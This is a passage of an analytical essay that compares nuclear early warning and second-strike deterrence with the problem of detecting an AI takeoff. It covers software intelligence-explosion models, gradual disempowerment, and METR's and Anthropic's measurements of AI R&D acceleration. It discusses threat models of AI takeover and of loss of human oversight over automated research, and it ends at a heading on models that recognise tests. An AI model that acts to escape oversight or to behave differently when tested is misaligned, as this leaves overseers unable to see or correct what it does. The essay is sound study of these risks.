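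The numbers are invented, and the model holds constant several things that vary in reality. The most important is *A*, which depends on the rival's forces. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, called this kind of threshold the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) argued that very vulnerable American forces would lower the threshold for the Soviet Union, because it would then lose less by striking first. If *A* falls from 60 to 20, a government with vulnerable forces and no warning gains by striking once it sees a 20% chance of attack. Ellsberg feared that even the ambiguous signs every warning system occasionally produces might then make a strike look rational.

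His example was a proposal to place unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. Few would have survived a Soviet surprise attack, but all could have taken part in an American one. They would have made waiting more dangerous for the Soviet Union while adding little to the retaliation it would face if it struck first.

The model also assigns no loss to peace. Wohlstetter warned that a Soviet government facing defeat in a smaller war, or revolt in its satellite states, might consider waiting riskier than striking first. If peace carries a loss of 20, the 60% in the table falls to 50%. Finally, the model leaves out false alarms, which are the main objection to launching on warning.

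### Launch on warning and its defenders

A government that has just received an alarm has to decide whether to fire at once or ride out what may be nothing. Let *r* be the probability that the attack is real. Firing costs *W* if it is and *A* if it is not, since the government has then started the war itself. Waiting costs *B* if the attack is real and nothing otherwise. Firing is cheaper only if

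*r* > *A* / (*A* + *B* − *W*)

With the same numbers, the government with vulnerable forces should fire once it is 63% sure of an attack, and the government with survivable forces only at 92%. If its forces are secure enough that *B* equals *W*, firing early has no benefit. These figures count only losses in the government's own country, and including the people a mistaken launch would kill elsewhere means a government should be even surer before firing. With the sensors described earlier, two independent alarms in calm times mean a real attack just under half the time, so neither government should fire. At 75%, for example, the government with vulnerable forces would launch and the other could wait.

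Critics of launch on warning argue that even very rare errors add up. Suppose a shared fault makes both sensors in a two-sensor system raise a false alarm together once in 100,000 days, or about 270 years. A government that always fired when they agreed would have roughly a 30% chance per century of starting a nuclear war by mistake. With two such governments facing each other, the chance would be about 50%. No government is known to fire automatically, and people caught the false alarms of the Cold War in time, but launch on warning leaves them very little time to do so. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called for strategic forces that do not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash.

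Defenders of acting on warning reply that waiting is dangerous too. Wohlstetter thought that keeping bombers on the ground until the evidence was unambiguous would make them more vulnerable, and therefore an attack more likely. He favoured a partial response that the US Air Force had recently adopted. Bombers took off on a serious but uncertain alarm and turned back unless they received a specific order to continue, so a crew whose radio failed during a false alarm would still turn back.

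Missiles do not allow this compromise, because a crew cannot safely recall one after launch. Wohlstetter concluded that a decision to launch them would have to wait for much clearer evidence, but missiles in silos may be destroyed during that wait. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives this as the reason many states plan to launch on warning. The argument is weaker for a country with enough submarines at sea, since it can lose every silo and still retaliate. Its defenders can still cite Wohlstetter's third hurdle, because a surviving submarine deters nobody if the order to retaliate cannot reach it and the crew has no instructions for that case.

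Whichever plan a country chooses, deterrence requires that the victim notice an attack and know who is responsible before the attack can succeed. A large nuclear strike usually meets this condition without satellites, because nobody could overlook the explosions. The victim may be less certain who launched it. Schelling mentions Arthur Lee Burns, an Australian scholar who studied how a third party might provoke a war between two others with an act whose source was unclear. The condition would also fail if a rival could quietly disable submarines over months or corrupt the networks that carry launch orders. The victim would then lose its ability to retaliate before anyone fired a missile, and an infrared satellite would have nothing to detect.

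### Would a second strike survive a rival's AI?

Schelling wrote in 1960 that the US Navy had to search for better ways of detecting submarines while hoping that the problem was insoluble. If it were solved, neither side could count on its second strike. Advanced AI makes this question urgent again, and not only for nuclear war. If a state gained a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would need a way to retaliate against any use of that lead to harm them. Submarines can retaliate after a first strike because they are hard to find, but AI itself offers no obvious equivalent. A lagging state's data centres are hard to hide, and a hidden copy of an older model might be little use against a far better one. The state's most plausible guarantee of retaliation is the nuclear force it already has.

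Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed alongside Lalwani by 80,000 Hours, thinks this guarantee could matter a good deal. He notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, but only a limited ability to coerce it on the issues it cares about most. Similarly, a nuclear state that fell behind in AI might still protect its territory and government. But a threat of nuclear war would be less credible against a rival that had only built a better AI and attacked nobody.

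Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider three ways AI might undermine a second strike: finding and destroying all the weapons, disabling the command networks, or intercepting the remaining missiles. They expect AI to help with each, but probably not to achieve any of them fully. Submarines are hard to find because oceans are vast and noisy and designers work hard to make them quiet. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. A missile defence that might cost the United States $3.5 trillion over 20 years could perhaps stop North Korea's arsenal, but not Russia's.

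The attacker's hardest problem may be that it has to find every submarine. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and its rival has a 95% chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, the rival finds all ten only 60% of the time. To find all ten 99% of the time, it would need a 99.9% chance of finding each. The chances might not be independent. A breakthrough that exposed one submarine might well expose the others, which would help the attacker, but a decoy that fooled the system once might also fool it ten times. The attacker could not learn which was more likely by rehearsing against the real targets.

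Defenders also have cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads and dummy missile launchers, that do not require AI as good as the attacker's. They can build more missiles, too. Schelling calculated that if each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, an attacker needs about 200 missiles to cut a force of 200 to 100, but about 2,400 to cut a force of 800 to 100.

Pimpale, by contrast, argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike technically feasible for the United States or China in the mid-2030s, chiefly by making surveillance and missile defence far cheaper to develop and deploy. In his view, much better missile defence might stop the weapons that survived a first strike, so the strike would not have to destroy them all. Defenders would respond, but the state with stronger AI could improve its systems faster than they could adapt. Pimpale estimates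 that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to develop this capability. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that nuclear weapons would protect a state only temporarily if it lacked a comparable AI base of its own.

Pimpale's case is stronger for software than for hardware, since AI tools for writing software are already in wide use. He accepts that research would at some point have to wait for people to run experiments, however capable AI became. Factories, launch sites and test ranges limit how quickly anyone can deploy new sensors and interceptors, and construction on that scale would be visible to a rival. The version of the attack he considers most feasible also depends on surprise in peacetime. A state that noticed the build-up could raise its alert level and send more submarines to sea, which would undo much of the attacker's advantage.

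The two sides disagree partly about what counts as success. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal achieves little, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long given more weight to damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that aims to limit damage might be tempted by a capability that would be inadequate under the classic theory.

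Speed could matter even more. Winter-Levy expects "windows of vulnerability" to open whenever AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. Over periods of a few years or decades, hidden forces have usually stayed ahead of efforts to find them, but not always. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised. In a fast takeoff, such a window might open within months. Political leaders would probably still hesitate to gamble on an untested system, and armed forces rarely adopt new technology as fast as it appears.

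A new network of undersea sensors would give a rival some notice that its submarines were in danger. But a state might use better AI to analyse satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. Winter-Levy warns that its rivals may not know that such a breakthrough has happened. They could also fear a breakthrough that has not happened. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* emphasises that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, can affect the risks countries take with AI in nuclear forces. In the model above, a government that stops trusting its submarines moves from the right-hand column to the left, whether or not its suspicion is correct. With no working sensors, its threshold for striking first falls from 86% to 60%. With good sensors, the threshold falls much less, so the government would have a strong reason to go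 back to relying on early warning.

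## Does an AI takeoff contain anything like a launch?

Early warning needs an event to detect. For a missile, that event is ignition, and engineers could design sensors for it because nobody disputes what a launch is. Researchers who study AI takeoff agree on much less. For example, they define recursive self-improvement in competing ways. Only some accounts of takeoff contain a moment that might set off an alarm.

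### Fast and continuous takeoffs

Good's 1965 argument seems to contain something like a launch, namely the completion of a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses economic models to show that it might not. Even if machines did all the research, progress could slow because new ideas became harder to find or because another input, such as data or computing power, ran short. It would also be hard to tell when Good's machine had been completed, since AI may surpass people at some intellectual activities long before others.

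In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by their length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He called the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work the crossover. This is probably the closest thing to ignition in any of these accounts. But nothing physical has to change when the system's share of the work passes one half, and the date depends on how one weighs a day of coding against a good idea. In a fast takeoff, the measurement would also come too late, and Bostrom warned that people might notice nothing unusual until they had already lost.

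In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff will be continuous. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, he reasoned, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. As a test, he proposed that world output should double within some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. At recent growth rates of about 3% a year, doubling takes more than 20 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, which would be easy to detect.

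This signal would be public but slow, since statisticians could confirm it only towards the end of the four years. It also depends on AI spreading through the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. If AI became much better at improving algorithms but lacked the data it needed for the broader abilities, research could accelerate for some time while the growth figures looked ordinary.

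### Losing control without an event

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a danger that could arise without a takeoff. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests. For example, a government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from discontented citizens. Losing economic power can also reduce people's political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect the economic power they have left.

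No AI has to rebel for this to happen, and each replacement may look sensible by itself. A firm that keeps human managers while its competitors use cheaper and better AI ones will lose business. An observer could track the decline through statistics such as the share of national income that goes to wages. But these figures change for many reasons, and no value marks the point after which people could no longer reverse the decline. Chan and colleagues see a related danger in automating the state, because someone who wanted to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate.

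Deterrence can do little about gradual disempowerment because nobody chooses it, so there is nobody to threaten. The danger is speculative, and a process that takes decades would give voters and governments many chances to resist. They would still have to agree on which of many small changes to oppose.

### The software feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give the most precise account of an intelligence explosion, one driven by software, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of computers stayed fixed. Better algorithms, training methods, data and tools could still make the AI better at research, without new factories. Their argument assumes only ordinary improvements that feed back into the research, not a sudden jump in ability.

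In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers will finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting shorter. But if each takes three times as many, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress slows.

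The general rule depends on one number, *r*, the returns to research. Each time the total research ever done doubles, software quality doubles *r* times. One doubling of quality therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the doubling before it. By then the AI workforce is twice as productive, so the time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. Progress accelerates if *r* is higher and slows if it is lower. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 10.7 months at *r* = 1.2 and 14.3 months at *r* = 0.8. The table shows how much better the software would be than at the start.

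| Years since AI took over the research | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 4.4 times | 3.6 times |
| 3 | 11 times | 6 times |
| 5 | 110 times | 14 times |
| 8 | 240,000 times | 40 times |

The explosion in the first column and the fizzle in the second look much the same for two years, and measurements of software progress are too coarse to tell them apart that early. Forethought cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. Suppose an analyst could time the second doubling with the same relative precision and measured 10.7 months. That result would be only about 1.8 times as probable at *r* = 1.2 as at *r* = 0.8. If the analyst had started with even odds of an explosion, the odds would still be less than two to one after almost two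 years.

At *r* = 1.2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinite quality after 110 months. That is probably not a date to watch for, since Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to get there, because some limit would take over first. Ord also shows that such growth requires the generation time, the time one system needs to produce the next, to shrink towards zero. Training runs can currently take three months or more. If they stayed that long, progress could still be extremely fast, but the curve would never become vertical.

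The most noticeable change might be an initial speed-up, which would be misleading because it wouldn't show whether progress would keep accelerating. Forethought guesses that once AI could do all the research, the doubling time of AI software might fall from about six months to one or two. The huge new AI workforce would cause this speed-up whether *r* was above or below 1. If the first doubling took one month and *r* was 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software would still improve about thirtyfold in less than a year, even though progress was slowing. If *r* was 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

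Even real acceleration may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of model development more than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI improves only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the total would fall only by half, and the spurt would end. An alarm that went off whenever progress sped up would therefore produce false alarms.

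### What is known about *r*

Researchers estimate *r* from past data by comparing growth in research effort with growth in software quality. Forethought collects central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic problem. The range for computer vision, the most relevant of these, is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson think such figures leave out important kinds of progress and put the present value at roughly 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed stock of computers would limit the number of experiments.

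*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives newer estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models have the highest central value, with a 90% interval from about 1.1 to 3.2. The widest of the three intervals runs from 0.4 to 2.7. Chan and colleagues put the averages into a slightly different version of the model and find that, if no bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

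Ho and Whitfill think their own evidence is weak. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, but work on language models also draws on ideas from computer vision. A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so the estimates may attribute to researchers some progress that came from computing power. If AI researchers multiplied while the computers available for experiments did not, each researcher would have less computing power to use. Under one standard assumption about how labour and computing power combine, accounting for this cuts every estimate of *r* to a third of its value, which is below 1 in every case.

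Much therefore depends on whether extra thinking can make up for limited computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that an explosion looks possible if it largely can. If it cannot, an explosion would require returns to research so strong that even a constant number of human researchers could produce one, and past AI progress shows no sign of such returns. Better-designed experiments might help, since results from small models sometimes predict how large ones will behave. The existing estimates are compatible with either column of the table, and METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does not think any known bottleneck is certain enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

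### Work behind closed doors

A state cannot hide a missile launch, even if it has hidden the missile for years. In an AI takeoff, the decisive activity would take place inside AI companies, out of public view. Toner and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies often use new models in their own work before the public can. If automated research became an important competitive advantage, a company might keep its best model to itself for longer, and outsiders would judge progress by an older one. Chan and colleagues add that existing reporting laws either do not properly cover this internal use or do not specify what companies must measure.

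A small example shows how much outsiders have to guess. In September 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, looked at a chart of OpenAI researchers' spending on AI coding agents. The median rose from about $150 a day in early July to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess was that staff had gained access in late July to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. He could make that guess only weeks afterwards, and only because he could see the company's internal spending.

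Even someone working inside an AI lab might see nothing remarkable during a takeoff. Anthropic writes that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, which traced it to a single debugging setting in about two hours. A person would normally need two or three days. Firing a missile is easy to distinguish from maintaining one, but a takeoff could consist of thousands of such repairs, each of them ordinary software maintenance.

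### A threshold the developer may not notice

A government knows when it has fired a missile because somebody gave the order, but an AI company could set off a self-sustaining acceleration without anyone deciding to. In the software model, the threshold is the point at which each doubling starts to take less time than the last. The company could confirm that it had crossed this threshold only after several doublings, and until then it could mistake a temporary growth spurt for sustained acceleration. It would have better data than outsiders but would still need to know which measure to watch. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, acknowledge that nobody has yet precisely defined the onset of an intelligence explosion.

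A company can also misjudge a model it has already built, because a model can improve after training through changes such as better prompts or software that lets it use other programs. An analysis cited by Forethought found that one such change often helped in a particular field as much as using five times more computing power in training, and occasionally as much as using a hundred times more. A model might therefore fall short of a threshold when its developer tests it, then pass it months later because somebody has written better tools for the model.

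The staff may understand less of the work as AI does more of it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If AI also designed the experiments and judged their results, people would have fewer chances to notice a change.

This is a problem for deterrence because threats work by influencing choices. A company or government that intended to respect a limit might still cross it by mistake, and the threat of punishment would not help it see where the limit was. So far, the argument rests more on the nature of AI research than on documented cases.

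It also has a limit, because companies do choose their direction. Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI has announced the goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A driver cannot feel when their blood alcohol passes the legal limit, but they know when they are ordering another drink, and the law can deter them from ordering it. Similarly, a threat aimed at AI developers would have to concern a step they can recognise, such as letting AI run research without human approval.

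### The case that people would notice

A takeoff might be much harder to miss than this suggests. According to a figure cited by Chan and colleagues, AI companies already spend a larger share of the American economy than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. Anthropic thinks chip factories, electricity or grid connections might determine the pace. AI that can do most research tasks will almost certainly arrive before AI that can do all of them, so progress should speed up before full automation and give people some notice.

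There may also be a delay between a takeoff in the laboratory and its effects elsewhere. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe expected that AI trained for AI research would need new data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in other fields. Governments could act during that delay if they knew what was happening in the laboratory.

These are good reasons to expect some warning, but most of it would be about the conditions for a takeoff rather than its start. In a software explosion, the buildings, chips and power lines could stay the same while the danger grew. Outsiders would have something like the strategic intelligence that NORAD weighed alongside its sensor data. That intelligence could make an attack seem more likely but could not show that one had begun.

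Even a long takeoff might leave little time after the first clear signs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes an 18-month scenario that runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Research speeds up along the way, so AI reaches the halfway point only after about 15 months, and a government that waited until then to act would have about three months left. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. A slower takeoff would leave more time at every stage, but the second half would still take less time than the first if progress kept accelerating.

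## How well can the speed of AI development be measured today?

A government that may have only months to act needs some way to measure how fast AI research is moving. Several rough measures exist. Like missile sensors, they can be judged by how often they are wrong and how late their results arrive.

In January 2026, Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle whether AI progress would accelerate or level off, so an intelligence explosion could be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Participants in their workshop held at least four views of how automation proceeds. In two, AI takes over more and more of the research, and the gains either compound, eventually a thousandfold, or fade. Some participants expected the tasks that AI cannot do to limit the pace of everything else, and others expected researchers to keep finding new work that only people could do. A rising share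 of automated work is consistent with all four views, at least at first.

### What to watch

The workshop participants still thought the data worth collecting. Toner and colleagues sorted the possible indicators into three kinds.

| Kind of indicator | Examples | Likely timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General abilities | Finishing tasks that take people a long time; handling "messy" tasks with vague goals or results that are hard to check; learning new facts and skills on the job | Early | Hard to define, and only indirectly about AI research |
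| Tests of research skill | Engineering; running experiments; proposing ideas; setting strategy | Early | Artificial conditions, and few tests of the harder skills |
| Signs inside companies | How research money is divided; hiring; the size of tasks that staff hand to AI; new kinds of work for people; the gap between internal and public models; the measured pace of technical progress; researchers' impressions | Late | Companies may keep the information secret or collect it inconsistently |

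Tests can detect a model's new ability before anyone relies on it. Signs inside companies, such as hiring figures, reflect real work but lag behind it. If AI took over research quickly, a company might sideline its researchers well before those figures changed.

The skills in the second row range from engineering at the lowest level to strategy at the highest. AI would have to reach the highest level before it could do all the research. Toner and colleagues knew of no tests for the top two levels, and they warned that evidence of progress at those levels might appear only shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggested measuring how long AI takes to move from each level to the next.

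### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was the first detailed outside assessment from within a leading AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

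METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

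The interval lies well above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but the interval covers only statistical error. When METR varied its method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

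METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former level. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and described in general terms what was missing. It also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

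An outsider therefore has to take the conclusion largely on trust. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This supports the conclusion, because a finding that contradicts the assessor's own expectations is usually stronger evidence than one that confirms them. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

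The result depends heavily on those unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who plotted only the public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models rule out that reading, so an observer without access to them might well have missed the acceleration.

METR's assessment also came late. It was published on 5 November 2026 but dates the change to around October 2025. METR estimates that in between, Anthropic made about two years' progress at the old rate. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because a new trend takes months to distinguish from noise. Mowshowitz recalls that an Anthropic document from about six weeks before the assessment had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

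### What Anthropic reports about itself

Developers have the best data, but their judgements of their own models can rest on very little evidence. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had already reached the top of the company's tests of autonomous work.

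In May, METR criticised both the survey and the argument built on it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the wording could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument left out the possibility that AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model.

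A survey of 16 employees is weak evidence. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had answered no to a question about the model's abilities, the result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 17% of the whole staff believing the answer was yes. The 16 could also all be wrong in the same direction.

Anthropic has since published more measurements, which show large gains in parts of AI development. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. The best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

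The estimate that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August is broader, so it is closer to what a government would want to know. But Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, and errors in their judgement would carry over into the estimate. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from a few months of these estimates that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such a short series cannot show whether Claude will come to lead the later, harder parts of research as quickly as it did the first 26%.

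In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models. Anthropic was less definite still in a private version of the report, which METR read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of 2, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

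The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic had set a doubling as one of its warning thresholds. If the 1.97 figure was as imprecise as METR's later estimate, it could not show whether the company had reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

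### From lines of code to research speed

The most widely quoted measurement is the eightfold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic reported, but it does not show how much more research this code represents. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to convert the figure into "researcher uplift", the factor by which a researcher's useful output has grown. He stresses that the method is his own and that some of his colleagues disagree with it.

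Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. He assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. In a standard economic model known as Cobb-Douglas, the uplift *U* depends on the increase in code, *M*, and on the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, β:

*U* = *M*^β

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

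That model assumes a fixed degree to which extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa therefore tried a more general model in which that degree can vary, and the result hardly changed.

| How easily code substitutes for other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
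| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for researchers' other work, they will spend less time on coding as it gets faster, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel. Anthropic could also find out how its researchers now divide their time and compare that with the last two columns.

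The result depends much more on β, which Kwa sets at one half because most people he asks find that reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%. Kwa also considers the likely case that AI helps less with difficult, important code than with simple code, which lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI may also make code wordier. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's new code is about 1.8 times as wordy as the old, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because output per person more than doubled between late 2025 and early 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

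Some of the code may have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to make things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. People may also spend longer on coding than is useful because AI has made it more fun. Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2, and he estimates it at about 2.5.

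Even a correct figure for how much AI raises researchers' productivity would overstate the speed-up in research, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rule proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The rule estimates the speed-up by raising the productivity multiplier to the power 0.55. Under this rule, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up research by a factor of about 1.8, and doubling the pace would require them to be about 3.5 times as productive.

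Asking researchers directly is simpler but has misled people. In the 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In March 2026, the median employee in an Anthropic survey reported a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would benefit the company as much as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

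### Why the tests are wearing out

A controlled trial assigns some tasks to be done with AI and others without it, then compares the results. This would avoid most of these problems, but METR can no longer easily run such a trial. METR (2026) found that its results had become unreliable because developers did not want to work without AI. Measuring how much the tools helped therefore became harder as they improved.

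Benchmarks have a similar problem. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured in hours of work for a human expert. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

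The estimate of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower, a difference equal to about two years of progress at the earlier rate. The model had solved nearly everything in the test, so the test could reveal little about how much further its abilities went. The test also had few long tasks, and for many of them METR had to guess how long a person would need.

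When AI models can already do most of the tasks in a test, small decisions by the analyst start to affect the results. METR (2026) corrected one error in its statistical model and found that the estimated time horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%, while those of older ones changed less. This makes an acceleration harder to detect, because the estimates for the newest models, which would show it, are the least certain.

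METR responded by building harder tests. The full title of the resulting update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

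Designing an evaluation is close to proposing ideas, the third rung of the workshop's ladder, for which Toner and colleagues had found no test in January. The poor results are therefore some evidence that models cannot yet reach the upper rungs. But a person has to judge each answer, so such tests are slow and expensive, and judges may disagree. By contrast, a program can check code or a mathematical answer in seconds, and developers can train a model on millions of such checks.

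The measured acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in tasks whose results are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration in three of four measures, all three weighted towards programming and mathematics. It did not find acceleration in the fourth, which tests models without outside tools, a setting that has received less attention in recent training. Epoch AI cautions that the gains may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

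Any figure for the speed of progress faces a more basic objection. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one degree is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. A score that rises twice as many points per year shows a doubled pace only if a point near the top represents as much progress as a point lower down. Nobody knows whether this is true of AECI. The figure of "1.9 times" is therefore less exact than it sounds, though comparing two periods on the same index can still show that something changed.

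### Models that recognise a test

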